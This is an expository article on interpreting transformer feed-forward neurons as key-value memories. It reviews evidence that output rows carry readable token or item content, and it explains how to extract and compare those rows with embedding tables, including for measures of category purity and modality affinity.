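# Reading feed-forward neurons in transformers as key-value memories, and measuring their category purity and modality affinity

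## How a feed-forward layer computes, and why it can be described as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. In the standard design, about two-thirds of the weights in a transformer's layers belong to feed-forward layers, each of which consists of thousands of small units called neurons. The key-value memory view interprets each neuron as a key, which determines the inputs that activate it, and an output row, a fixed vector that the active neuron adds to the model's internal representation. The model also stores a vector of the same length for every word in its vocabulary, so a researcher can look up which words an output row most resembles and use them as a hint about what the neuron does.

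The lookup also works when the vocabulary includes more than text. *Catalog-Native LLM* (Shirkavand, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a recommender system whose vocabulary contains shop products as well as words, and summarizes the resulting lists in a few numbers. Category purity is the share of the products nearest to an output row that belong to the most common category among them. Modality affinity measures whether the row is closer to products or to words. Both numbers describe only output rows, so their meaning depends on how the model uses those rows.

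### From tokens to scores

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a vector from its embedding table, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 896 numbers, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

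The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention lets each position in the sequence take in information from other positions. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Each layer computes an update, which the model adds to the vector the layer received.

The running sum at a position is its residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe the parts of a model as reading from this stream and writing to it. A neuron in the second block and a neuron in the twentieth add their vectors to the same sum. (Normalisation steps also rescale the vector along the way. Written formulas usually leave them out.)

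The last block is followed by the output head, a matrix that again holds one vector per token. To score a token, the model takes the dot product of that token's output vector and the final representation, multiplying matching components and adding the results. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

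### The layer as a sum over neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the feed-forward layer, without its constant bias terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V.$$

Here $x$ is the vector of $d$ numbers at one position. The matrices $K$ and $V$ both have $d$ columns and one row per neuron. Multiplying $x$ by $K^\top$ takes the dot product of $x$ with each row of $K$, giving one number per neuron. The function $f$ acts on each of those numbers separately. In the original transformer $f$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the result by $V$ then gives a vector of $d$ numbers again.

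Written out row by row, the same formula is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

For neuron $i$, the key $k_i$ is row $i$ of $K$, and the output row $v_i$ is row $i$ of $V$. The literature often calls $v_i$ the value vector. The number $m_i$ is the neuron's coefficient. This rewriting is exact because it only spells out the matrix product.

After training, the keys and output rows stay the same for every input, and only the coefficients change. A neuron can therefore add only a multiple of its output row to the residual stream, which is why the row is worth reading. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 4,864 neurons in each of its 24 feed-forward layers, so there are 116,736 rows to read.

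A toy layer with three dimensions and two neurons shows the arithmetic. Let the keys be $k_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0, 1, 1)$, and the output rows $v_1 = (2, 0, 1)$ and $v_2 = (0, -1, 3)$. For the input $x = (1, 2, -1)$ the dot products with the keys are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone and they become the coefficients. The layer's output is

$$3 \cdot (2, 0, 1) + 1 \cdot (0, -1, 3) = (6, -1, 6),$$

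and the residual stream moves from $(1, 2, -1)$ to $(7, 1, 5)$. Now take the input $(2, -1, 0)$. The dot products are 1 and −1, ReLU sets the second to zero, and the layer adds just one copy of the first output row, $(2, 0, 1)$.

### Where the word "memory" comes from

The comparison is with an older kind of network. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, trained a model to answer questions about very short stories. In one of them Sam picks up an apple, walks into the bedroom and drops the apple, and the question is where the apple is. The network turns each sentence of the story into two vectors, one for matching and one for retrieval, and it turns the question into a vector too. It takes the dot product of the question with every matching vector, puts the results through a softmax, and uses the resulting weights to add up the retrieval vectors. In the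 notation of Geva and colleagues this is

$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(xK^\top)V.$$

As a formula it differs from the feed-forward layer only in the softmax, which Geva and colleagues point out. The difference does matter, though. Softmax weights are always positive and always sum to one, so one memory can only gain weight if another loses it. With ReLU each neuron's coefficient depends on its own key alone, and the whole layer can output zero. The toy layer makes this visible:

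| Input | Dot products with the keys | Output with ReLU | Softmax weights | Output with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1) | 3 and 1 | (6, −1, 6) | 0.88 and 0.12 | (1.76, −0.12, 1.24) |
| (2, −1, 0) | 1 and −1 | (2, 0, 1) | 0.88 and 0.12 | (1.76, −0.12, 1.24) |

Softmax depends only on the gaps between the dot products. The gap is 2 in both rows, so the memory network gives the same output for both, while the ReLU layer gives two quite different outputs.

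A second difference, not visible in the formula, is where the memories come from. The 2015 network computes new memories from the sentences of each story it receives. A feed-forward layer's keys and output rows are weights, so if they are a memory of anything, it is of the training data.

Four years later, *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues, 2019), which has the same first author, introduced a model that removes both differences. The researchers observed that replacing ReLU with softmax turns the feed-forward layer into attention over a fixed set of vectors. They removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention layer extra pairs of key and value vectors, called persistent vectors, which are learned during training and do not depend on the input.

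A model with persistent vectors and 114 million parameters reached 1.08 bits per character on text8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character. The earlier Transformer-XL needed 277 million parameters for the same score. The smaller model did badly without any persistent vectors.

This is decent evidence that a module in the shape of a memory can do a feed-forward layer's job, but weaker evidence that ordinary feed-forward layers already work that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained a version that kept the separate feed-forward layers and only swapped ReLU for softmax, and it did worse than the merged design. Geva and colleagues similarly object that the 2019 experiment reveals little about the role of feed-forward layers in a standard transformer. They instead examined what the keys and output rows of a trained model contain.

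The analogy is older than either paper. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces it to an appendix in the third version of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. It also gives a good reason to be careful with the word "memory", by showing that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is exactly equivalent to its starting weights plus an attention operation over every input it saw in training. A layer can therefore have key-value form without storing anything readable. Even a feed-forward layer with random weights satisfies the sum formula as well as a trained one does, so experiments are needed to determine whether the output rows hold anything readable.

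### Gated layers and negative coefficients

Most current models no longer use the plain ReLU layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several gated versions, in which each neuron has two input vectors where it used to have one. The most popular is SwiGLU. Its coefficient is a product:

$$m_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

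The vector $g_i$ is the gate and $u_i$ is the linear input. Swish resembles ReLU for large inputs but dips slightly below zero for small negative ones.

The extra vector requires a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer, to keep the amount of computation the same. The held-out log-perplexity, an error measure for which lower is better, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the improvement to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Model developers have adopted SwiGLU anyway. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use it, and Google's Gemma-2 uses a close relative, GeGLU.

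A gated layer's output is still a sum over neurons, and *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) writes each term as a coefficient times a value vector, as before. But "key" becomes ambiguous, because two vectors now share its role. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) use "key" for the vector inside the Swish.

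More importantly for reading output rows, the coefficient can now be strongly negative. Suppose the first toy neuron, with output row $(2, 0, 1)$, has gate vector $(1, 1, 0)$ and linear input vector $(0, 0, 1)$. For $x = (1, 2, -1)$, the gate's dot product is 3, and Swish(3) is about 2.86. The linear input's dot product is −1, so the coefficient is about −2.86. The neuron therefore adds about $(-5.72, 0, -2.86)$, which points in the opposite direction to its output row. If the last component of $x$ were 1 instead of −1, the coefficient would be about +2.86.

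Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron near the end of the trained language model OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" only if its coefficient is negative, and suppresses it if the coefficient is positive. A list of the tokens closest to this neuron's output row would therefore miss its most important word, "when".

Other neurons have a function whether their coefficient is positive or negative. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) shows one with a coefficient of +2.76 on a line of code full of comparisons and minus signs, and −4.53 on a sentence that begins "Still, it wasn't until 1817".

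Because Swish dips slightly below zero, a slightly negative gate dot product flips the sign of the coefficient relative to what the linear input alone would give. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that normally removes the word "again" from the residual stream but in some contexts reinforces it through this sign flip.

They also point out that reversing the signs of both the linear input vector and the output row leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Two models could thus compute the same thing on every input while one has the output row $v$ and the other has $-v$, and their lists of nearest tokens would have little or nothing in common. We can therefore interpret the sign of an output row in a gated layer only if we know which sign the coefficient usually takes.

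### Tied and untied embedding tables

A transformer needs a vector for each token in two places, at the input and in the output head. Tied models, such as the original transformer, GPT-2 and BERT, use the same table of vectors in both places, while untied models learn a separate table for each.

Weight tying is attractive mainly because it makes the model smaller. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), the two tables together would make up over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a second table would add 151,936 × 896, or about 136 million, parameters to the model's 490 million.

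Small models are more likely than large ones to tie their input and output embedding tables. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists tied tables for the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models and untied ones at 7B. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B as untied. It is less clear which choice gives the better model, size aside. In *onóna* (2026), a 142-million-parameter model performed very slightly worse with an untied head, while earlier work on multilingual benchmarks found that separate tables helped.

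An untied model has separate input and output embeddings for each token, so comparing an output row with "the embedding of a token" is ambiguous. *Representational Capacity* (2026) measured the angle between each token's input and output vectors in several untied models and found them largely orthogonal. An output row might therefore be close to a token's vector in one table and far from it in the other.

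A tied model uses the same table for input and output, so there is only one to choose. That table resembles the output tables of comparable untied models more than their input tables, probably because the training signal from the output dominates it early in training. Shirkavand and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tied model, and their recommender's output head reuses the table they added for products.

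### What counts as a modality

A modality here is a kind of input. Examples are text tokens, catalog item tokens (each standing for a single product, film or game), image patches (small squares cut from a picture) and sound frames (short slices of a recording).

Shirkavand and colleagues speak of "text and catalog modalities", which is reasonable because the vectors for words and items come from different evidence. A word's vector reflects how people use the word in text, while an item's vector, in their system, reflects which items the same users chose. In much of machine learning, however, "modality" suggests different senses, such as sight and hearing. By that standard a word and a product code look like the same modality, since both are symbols with a row in an embedding table.

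Image patches and sound frames usually have no row in any table. Instead, a separate network, the encoder, computes a vector for each one from the pixels or the waveform. A researcher can find the items nearest to an output row directly from the model's weights, but to find the nearest images, they must first choose a collection of pictures and run them through the encoder.

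## The evidence that output rows carry readable content

The case for reading output rows began with two studies of language models that are very small by today's standards. In 2020, Geva and colleagues wrote the feed-forward layer as a sum over keys and output rows. They studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, so the model has 65,536 keys and as many output rows. Most claims that output rows stand for concepts come from a 2022 follow-up. Newer work on larger models supports some of these findings and weakens the evidence for others.

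### What activates a neuron

The researchers drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed the coefficient on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. (The sentence "She plays chess" has three prefixes: "She", "She plays" and the whole sentence.) They gave the 25 prefixes with the largest coefficients to graduate students in language processing (one student per neuron), who looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

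The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. One neuron in layer 1 responds to prefixes that end in "substitutes". One in layer 6 responds to sentences about the military that end in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responds to sentences about television shows, which need not share any particular word. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly repeated words, often the last word of the prefix, while those in layers 10 to 16 were mostly topics. As a check, the researchers deleted single tokens from the best prefixes of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token changed the coefficient more than deleting the first, but deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers.

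Three prefixes out of 25 is a low threshold, and the students saw only the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons have a positive coefficient. If that also holds for the training text, an average neuron is active on more than ten million prefixes. Its behavior on the rest of them may be quite different from its behavior on the top 25.

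### Whether the output row fits the key

If the layer works as a memory, a neuron whose key detects a pattern should have an output row that promotes the words that follow the pattern. To test this, Geva and colleagues multiplied each output row by the output embedding table, which gives one score per token, and took the highest-scoring token. This step needs no input, because a positive coefficient scales all the scores equally and does not change their order. They then found the training prefix that activated the neuron most strongly and compared the word after it with the top-scoring token.

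In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the share of matches rose to 3.5%. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004% of the time, so 3.5% is nearly 9,000 times the rate expected by chance.

That factor is weaker evidence than it seems, because some words are much more common than others. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of English prose, so a row that always ranked "the" first could also score about 3.5%. A fairer control would pair each output row with the best prefix of a different neuron.

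Individual rows give better evidence of a real link. The researchers picked the 100 rows that put the most probability on their top token, 97 of which came from layers 11 to 16, and checked each against its neuron's 50 best prefixes. For 46 of the 100 rows, at least one of those prefixes continued with the row's top token. A few rows matched far more often. One row in layer 15 has the top token "part", and 92% of its neuron's best prefixes continue with that word, as in "owing in large part". For a row in layer 16 with the top token "line", the match rate is 84%, with examples such as "ship of the line". Word frequency probably doesn't explain rates that high. But a row for "jail" matched only two of its 50 prefixes, and these 100 rows were the most promising of 65,536.

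### How the rows add up

Even a row with a clear top token rarely determines the top token of its layer's output. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 new prefixes through the model and applied the output table to each layer's whole output and to each row. In every layer, for at least 68% of the prefixes, the top token of the whole output matched none of the 4,096 rows' top tokens. When there was a match, the token was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the input had fewer than five tokens in 43%.

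A sum of rows can rank a word first even if none of the individual rows does. Suppose one row gives "coffee" a score of 3, "tea" 2 and "milk" 0, while another gives "milk" 3, "tea" 2 and "coffee" 0. If both rows have a coefficient of 1, "tea" ranks first in the sum with 4, and the other two words score 3 each.

The same thing happens when the model adds the layer's output to the residual stream. Usually the stream's top token stays the same. When it changes, the new top token is rarely the layer's own, and more often one that ranked first in neither the stream nor the layer's output. The researchers examined 100 such changes in the last layer by hand. In 34 of them the model moved to a related word, such as from "later" to "earlier", and in 66 to an unrelated one, such as from "people" to "same". They suggest that the layer may work partly by ruling out the stream's top token, so that another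 takes its place.

### From next words to concepts

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) loosened the claim by requiring only that an output row promote a group of tokens with something in common, rather than predict the next word.

They first worked out what adding one row does to the token probabilities. Let $e_w$ be the output vector of token $w$, and let $x$ be the residual stream. Before the update, the token's score is $e_w \cdot x$. After neuron $i$ adds its row $v_i$ with coefficient $m_i$, the score is $e_w \cdot x + m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$. The softmax exponentiates the scores, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so

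$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp\big(m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)\big).$$

The row therefore multiplies each token's weight by a factor specific to that token. Ranking tokens by their dot product with an output row is formally justified because the dot product $e_w \cdot v_i$ does not depend on the input and the coefficient $m_i$ is the same for every token.

Geva and colleagues also state that a token becomes more probable whenever its term $m_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$ is positive. This is not quite right, because the softmax divides by the new total. A token gains only if its factor is larger than the average factor, weighted by the old probabilities. Here is an example with three tokens and a coefficient of 1:

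| Token | Probability before | Dot product with the row | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.50 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.78 |
| tea | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| bus | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The probability of "tea" falls by almost half even though its dot product is positive, so the ranking of the tokens is more informative than the sign of any one score.

The formula also leaves out normalization, and for any layer but the last it describes the probabilities the model would give if it stopped at that layer. To check the effect of leaving out normalization, the researchers normalized the rows in GPT-2 before ranking the tokens. The top-30 lists with and without normalization shared 23 or 24 tokens on average, an intersection over union of 64.5%. For random vectors the overlap was about zero.

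### Reading the lists

For the main experiment, graduate students read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each row and marked any pattern shared by at least four. They read 160 rows from the 2020 WikiText model, now called WikiLM, and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. Each list took 8.5 minutes on average. A typical GPT-2 row with a clear pattern has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top of its list.

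The students also read lists from ten random vectors, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real rows, and lists from the summed outputs of whole layers. The table gives the share of tokens that fit some pattern, not counting patterns that consist only of very common words or punctuation for the real rows and whole layers:

| Source of the list | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
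|---|---|---|
| Output rows | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The random vectors are the most useful part of this study, because people who look for patterns in 30 words will find some even when none exist. Without them, the 55.1% would mean little. (Category purity has the same problem, since its chance level is also above zero.) The type of pattern matters too. In WikiLM, every pattern in the random lists consisted of names, which fill much of that model's vocabulary. In GPT-2, patterns of meaning covered 24.9% of the tokens from real rows but only 4% of those from random vectors, a much larger ratio than 37% to 16%. Ten random vectors is a small sample, but a difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

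The low figures for whole layers are consistent with the coffee and tea example. Adding hundreds of rows together obscures whatever each one contains, which is a good reason to read them separately.

One published annotation shows how much judgment this involved. In a list from a row in layer 6 of WikiLM, 24 of the 30 words relate to position or direction, among them "front", "ahead", "rear", "aft" and "north". The student left out "hind", which clearly belongs there but whose dictionary note described a spotted fish. The same student marked a second pattern, naming, based on three words, although the instructions required four. Geva and colleagues think the task's difficulty made their figures too low. The omission of "hind" supports that, but the naming pattern is an error that would make the figures too high.

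Readable rows appeared at every depth. Depending on the layer, 40% to 70% of the tokens fit a pattern in WikiLM, and 20% to 65% in GPT-2. This is compatible with the 2020 result that the rows of layers 1 to 10 in the same WikiLM model almost never matched the next word, because the two experiments measured different things. A row can promote a coherent group of words for directions even if none of them is likely to follow the text that activates the neuron. A coherent list in a lower layer shows that the row's direction is related to the vocabulary, but doesn't show whether the model uses it to promote those words.

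### Switching rows on

The 2022 study also tested whether the lists predict what a row does. In a search that took under five minutes, Geva and colleagues looked through GPT-2's rows for words such as "safe" and "peace" and chose ten rows whose top tokens looked harmless and polite. One promotes "thank" and "thanks" in various spellings, and another promotes "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". The researchers then fixed the coefficients of all ten rows at 3, a fairly high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce very toxic text. Perspective, an automatic classifier, scored the continuations.

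| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unchanged | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten rows chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten rows with non-toxic top tokens, drawn at random | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, an earlier method | 37.2% | 23.9 |

Toxicity fell by 47%, more than with self-debiasing or with a list of banned words, which left toxicity at 46.9%. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose by about 17%, meaning that the model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

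The third row of the table is a partial control. It used ten output rows whose top tokens Perspective rated as harmless but had no common theme of safety or politeness. These reduced toxicity by only 10%, so the content of the lists matters. However, the hand-picked rows also disturbed the model more, and making a model write worse text may be enough to make that text less toxic. Ten unrelated rows that raise perplexity to the same 25.3 would be a better comparison. The experiment also forced on all ten rows at every step, so it shows little about what one of them does when the model activates it by itself.

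In normal use, contributions are spread across many neurons. A neuron's contribution here is the size of its coefficient times the length of its row. The ten largest contributions in a layer typically made up about 5% of the total, and over 10% in some layers. That is a large share for 0.24% of the neurons, but most of the total still came from the others.

### Neurons against sparse autoencoders

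After these studies, the field mostly moved away from neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) describes how researchers came to see neurons as the wrong unit and turned to trained substitutes. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Each feature has a fixed vector and a coefficient, as a neuron does, but training pushes most of the coefficients to zero.

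Ye and colleagues pointed out that few people had checked whether SAE features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. They ran both through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and added the neurons of a randomly initialized model as a baseline. The table shows results from two of the tests for a middle layer of each of two models. The probing test measures how well a simple classifier can detect a property such as sentiment from a handful of features. In the description test, a language model describes a feature in words and then uses the description to predict which new texts activate it.

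| Test | Model | Neurons | Ten strongest neurons only | SAE | Random model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Gemma-2-2B | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Probing | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.879 | 0.837 |
| Description | Gemma-2-2B | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.679 |
| Description | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

For the second column of scores, the researchers kept the ten largest coefficients on each token and set the rest to zero. This brings neurons within about 0.01 of the SAE on the description test but worsens their probing results.

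Neurons and SAE features do score nearly the same, as Ye and colleagues conclude. But the last column shows that an untrained model with random weights scores 0.798 on a test where the trained neurons score 0.827, so much of each score evidently comes from the input text or the test itself. In the description test, as Ye and colleagues describe it, exactly two of the 14 texts in each trial activate the feature. A program that always answered "inactive" would therefore get 12 of 14 right, or 0.86, which is better than any of the description scores in the table. The absolute scores therefore mean very little, though the differences between columns may still be meaningful.

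Other tests in the set did separate the methods. SAEs tend to split a simple concept across many features, while neurons hardly do so (0.087 against 0.000 in Gemma). But the random model's neurons hardly do so either, so the lack of splitting is not evidence of readable content. SAEs were clearly better at removing an unwanted correlation, such as the one between gender and profession (0.170 against 0.041). Ye and colleagues advise caution about this result because the scores varied greatly with the settings.

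One of the researchers also examined 50 neurons and 50 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, along with two other kinds of feature. The researcher saw the ten texts that activated each neuron or feature most strongly, without knowing where the neuron or feature came from, and labeled 36 of the 50 neurons and 35 of the 50 SAE features "uninterpretable". Of the other 14 neurons, six responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word, and eight to a concept.

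This result is very different from the one in 2020, when students found a pattern for every neuron they examined. Some of the difference may come from the model, but the standards also differed. In 2020 a pattern in three texts out of 25 was enough, while Ye and colleagues required a clear pattern across ten. A single reader also judged all 50 neurons, which came from one layer of one model. Both experiments used the texts that activate a neuron, so neither directly measured how many output rows in a modern model have a readable list of tokens.

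Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate a whole feed-forward layer. They counted each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative coefficients. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over the full range of activations they were clearly harder to interpret.

Neurons were also poor at detecting very specific content. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the unit that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated that unit most contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and in close to 0% for neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", the three neurons that appear in layer 22 each respond to unrelated things as well as to "red".

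An output row that mixes several meanings is hard to interpret from a single ranked list of tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* tries to address this by splitting a neuron's weight vectors into groups of related tokens. On 150 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on these groups were better than those based on the strongest inputs and a single list of 50 tokens.

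### A model whose lookups can be listed

All these studies face the same difficulty on the input side. The residual stream that reaches a feed-forward layer mixes the token with everything attention has brought in from the context, so nobody can list the possible inputs. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, a study from Apple, changed the model to remove the difficulty. In their design each feed-forward layer receives only the original embedding of the current token:

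$$x_{L+1} = x_L + \mathrm{Attn}(x_L) + \mathrm{FF}_L(x_0).$$

Here $x_L$ is the residual stream on entering layer $L$ and $x_0$ is the token's embedding. Attention works as usual. Each feed-forward layer has one possible input for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, so one can compute the coefficients and output for every input in advance. After training, a table of these outputs can replace the feed-forward weights.

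With the full list of inputs, the researchers could group tokens by the neurons they activate. In the first layer of a model with about a billion parameters, they found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places, and tokens remained well clustered in later layers. This shows that similar tokens use similar neurons, but it is evidence about the coefficients, and the content of the output rows needs separate examination. Some clustering should also appear whatever the layer has learned, because any smooth function would activate similar neurons for tokens with similar embeddings.

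The price is a weaker model. These are the perplexities after training on 50 billion tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters outside the lookup table | C4 (web text) | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737M | 737M | 19.7 | 25.5 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.1 | 30.0 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.9 | 27.3 |
| Standard | 265M | 265M | 23.2 | 32.2 |

At equal total size, MemoryLLM is 12% worse than a standard model on C4 and 18% worse on WikiText-2. It compares better if one counts only the parameters that must sit in fast memory, since a MemoryLLM with 245 million parameters outside the table outperforms a standard model with 265 million. The loss at equal size is not surprising, because a word like "bank" gets the same feed-forward output in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and attention alone has to distinguish the two meanings.

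Flex-MemoryLLM, a compromise, moves up to three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters into a linear part that takes the normal residual stream as input. With about 1.2 billion total parameters, it performs close to the standard model, but its linear part is as hard to list as before.

*STEM* (2026) made a smaller change to gated layers, in which each neuron has a gate and a linear input. Replacing the linear input with a value looked up for each token improved results, but replacing the gate in the same way made them worse. Context seems to matter most for deciding how strongly a neuron should respond.

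Jaiswal and colleagues also tested what the feed-forward memory is for by scaling down the output of all the feed-forward layers in their model and measuring its scores on various tasks. Halving the output cut accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage from 36% to 11%, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.1% to 61.3%. They conclude that recalling facts depends on the memory more than reasoning does.

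This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the reasoning scores had almost no room to fall. Answering "yes" to every BoolQ question gets about 62%. On Winogrande, where guessing gets about 50%, the full model scored just 52%. The best support comes from PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, on which the model's score fell only from 70% to 68%.

### Depth and the weight of a single neuron

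The evidence that output rows carry readable content is stronger for many rows taken together than for any single row. It is also stronger in upper layers than in lower ones, which the output table fits poorly. Researchers often apply that table to the residual stream partway through a model, a technique called the logit lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this assumes the stream is already in the format the output head expects, which may not be true in early layers.

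*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers, where the assumption fails, most of the top tokens under the logit lens came from outside the 1,000 most frequent ones. This is probably because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside the top 1,000, so an almost arbitrary ranking would give the same result. An output row in an early layer writes to the same stream, so its list of top tokens may be just as arbitrary. The row may well have a clear function even if it has little to do with any word, for example if the key of a later neuron responds to it.

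Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar difference with depth using transcoders. Some transcoder features are near copies of single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions. These copies account for almost none of the features' activations in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, but for over half from the middle of the model onward. They warn that the early figure depends partly on how the transcoder is trained. Still, the difference suggests that single neurons are a more natural unit in the upper half of a model than in the lower half.

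Some individual neurons also matter a great deal, at least for narrow questions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 of the more than 450,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form in sentences like "The parents are". They also asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling the coefficient of one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. They found this neuron by tracing which neurons contributed most to the answer, without looking at the tokens nearest to its output row.

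## How to compare an output row with token or item embeddings

The comparison multiplies the output rows by an embedding table and sorts the results, which takes only a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to multiply. A wrong choice rarely causes an error message, because any vector of the right length gives a ranked list of tokens.

### Extracting the output rows

Papers and software differ on whether a neuron's output row is a row or a column of the layer's last matrix. Shirkavand and colleagues define the matrix with one row per neuron, while *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* defines it with one column per neuron. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues call the output vectors columns, although the matrix shape they give makes them rows.

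PyTorch's standard linear layer keeps one row of weights for each number the layer outputs. The last feed-forward matrix, usually called the down-projection, therefore has the shape 896 × 4,864 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and each neuron's output row is stored as a column. The Hugging Face version of GPT-2 uses the opposite layout and stores it as a row.

The length of the extracted vector usually shows whether the axis is right. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it should be 896, the length of an embedding. A vector taken along the wrong axis has 4,864 numbers, and multiplying it by the embedding table fails. This check doesn't work when a layer has as many neurons as the embedding has dimensions, because the matrix is square and vectors along either axis have the same length. This could happen in a recommender. Some of the models that Shirkavand and colleagues built have an item expert, a separate feed-forward network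 that processes only item tokens, beside the one that processes text. They sometimes shrink the item expert to a quarter of the original layer's size, and many older models have exactly four neurons per dimension.

Checking the length also won't catch the use of the wrong matrix. A gated layer has three, and the gate and linear input vectors have the same length as the output rows. A safer test is to run the layer on one input, multiply each neuron's coefficient by its supposed output row, and add up the results. The sum should match the layer's actual output, apart from rounding error and any constant bias.

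Reading the input vectors can also be useful, but they show what a neuron responds to rather than what it writes. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, applied the output head of Llama 3.1 8B to the linear input vectors, which are stored in the up-projection matrix. Decoding all 458,752 neurons took less than eight seconds on one graphics card. Neuron 1,442 in layer 26 scored highly for "dog", "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. Fixing this neuron's output at strongly positive values raised the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to over 0.9, and strongly negative values lowered it to zero.

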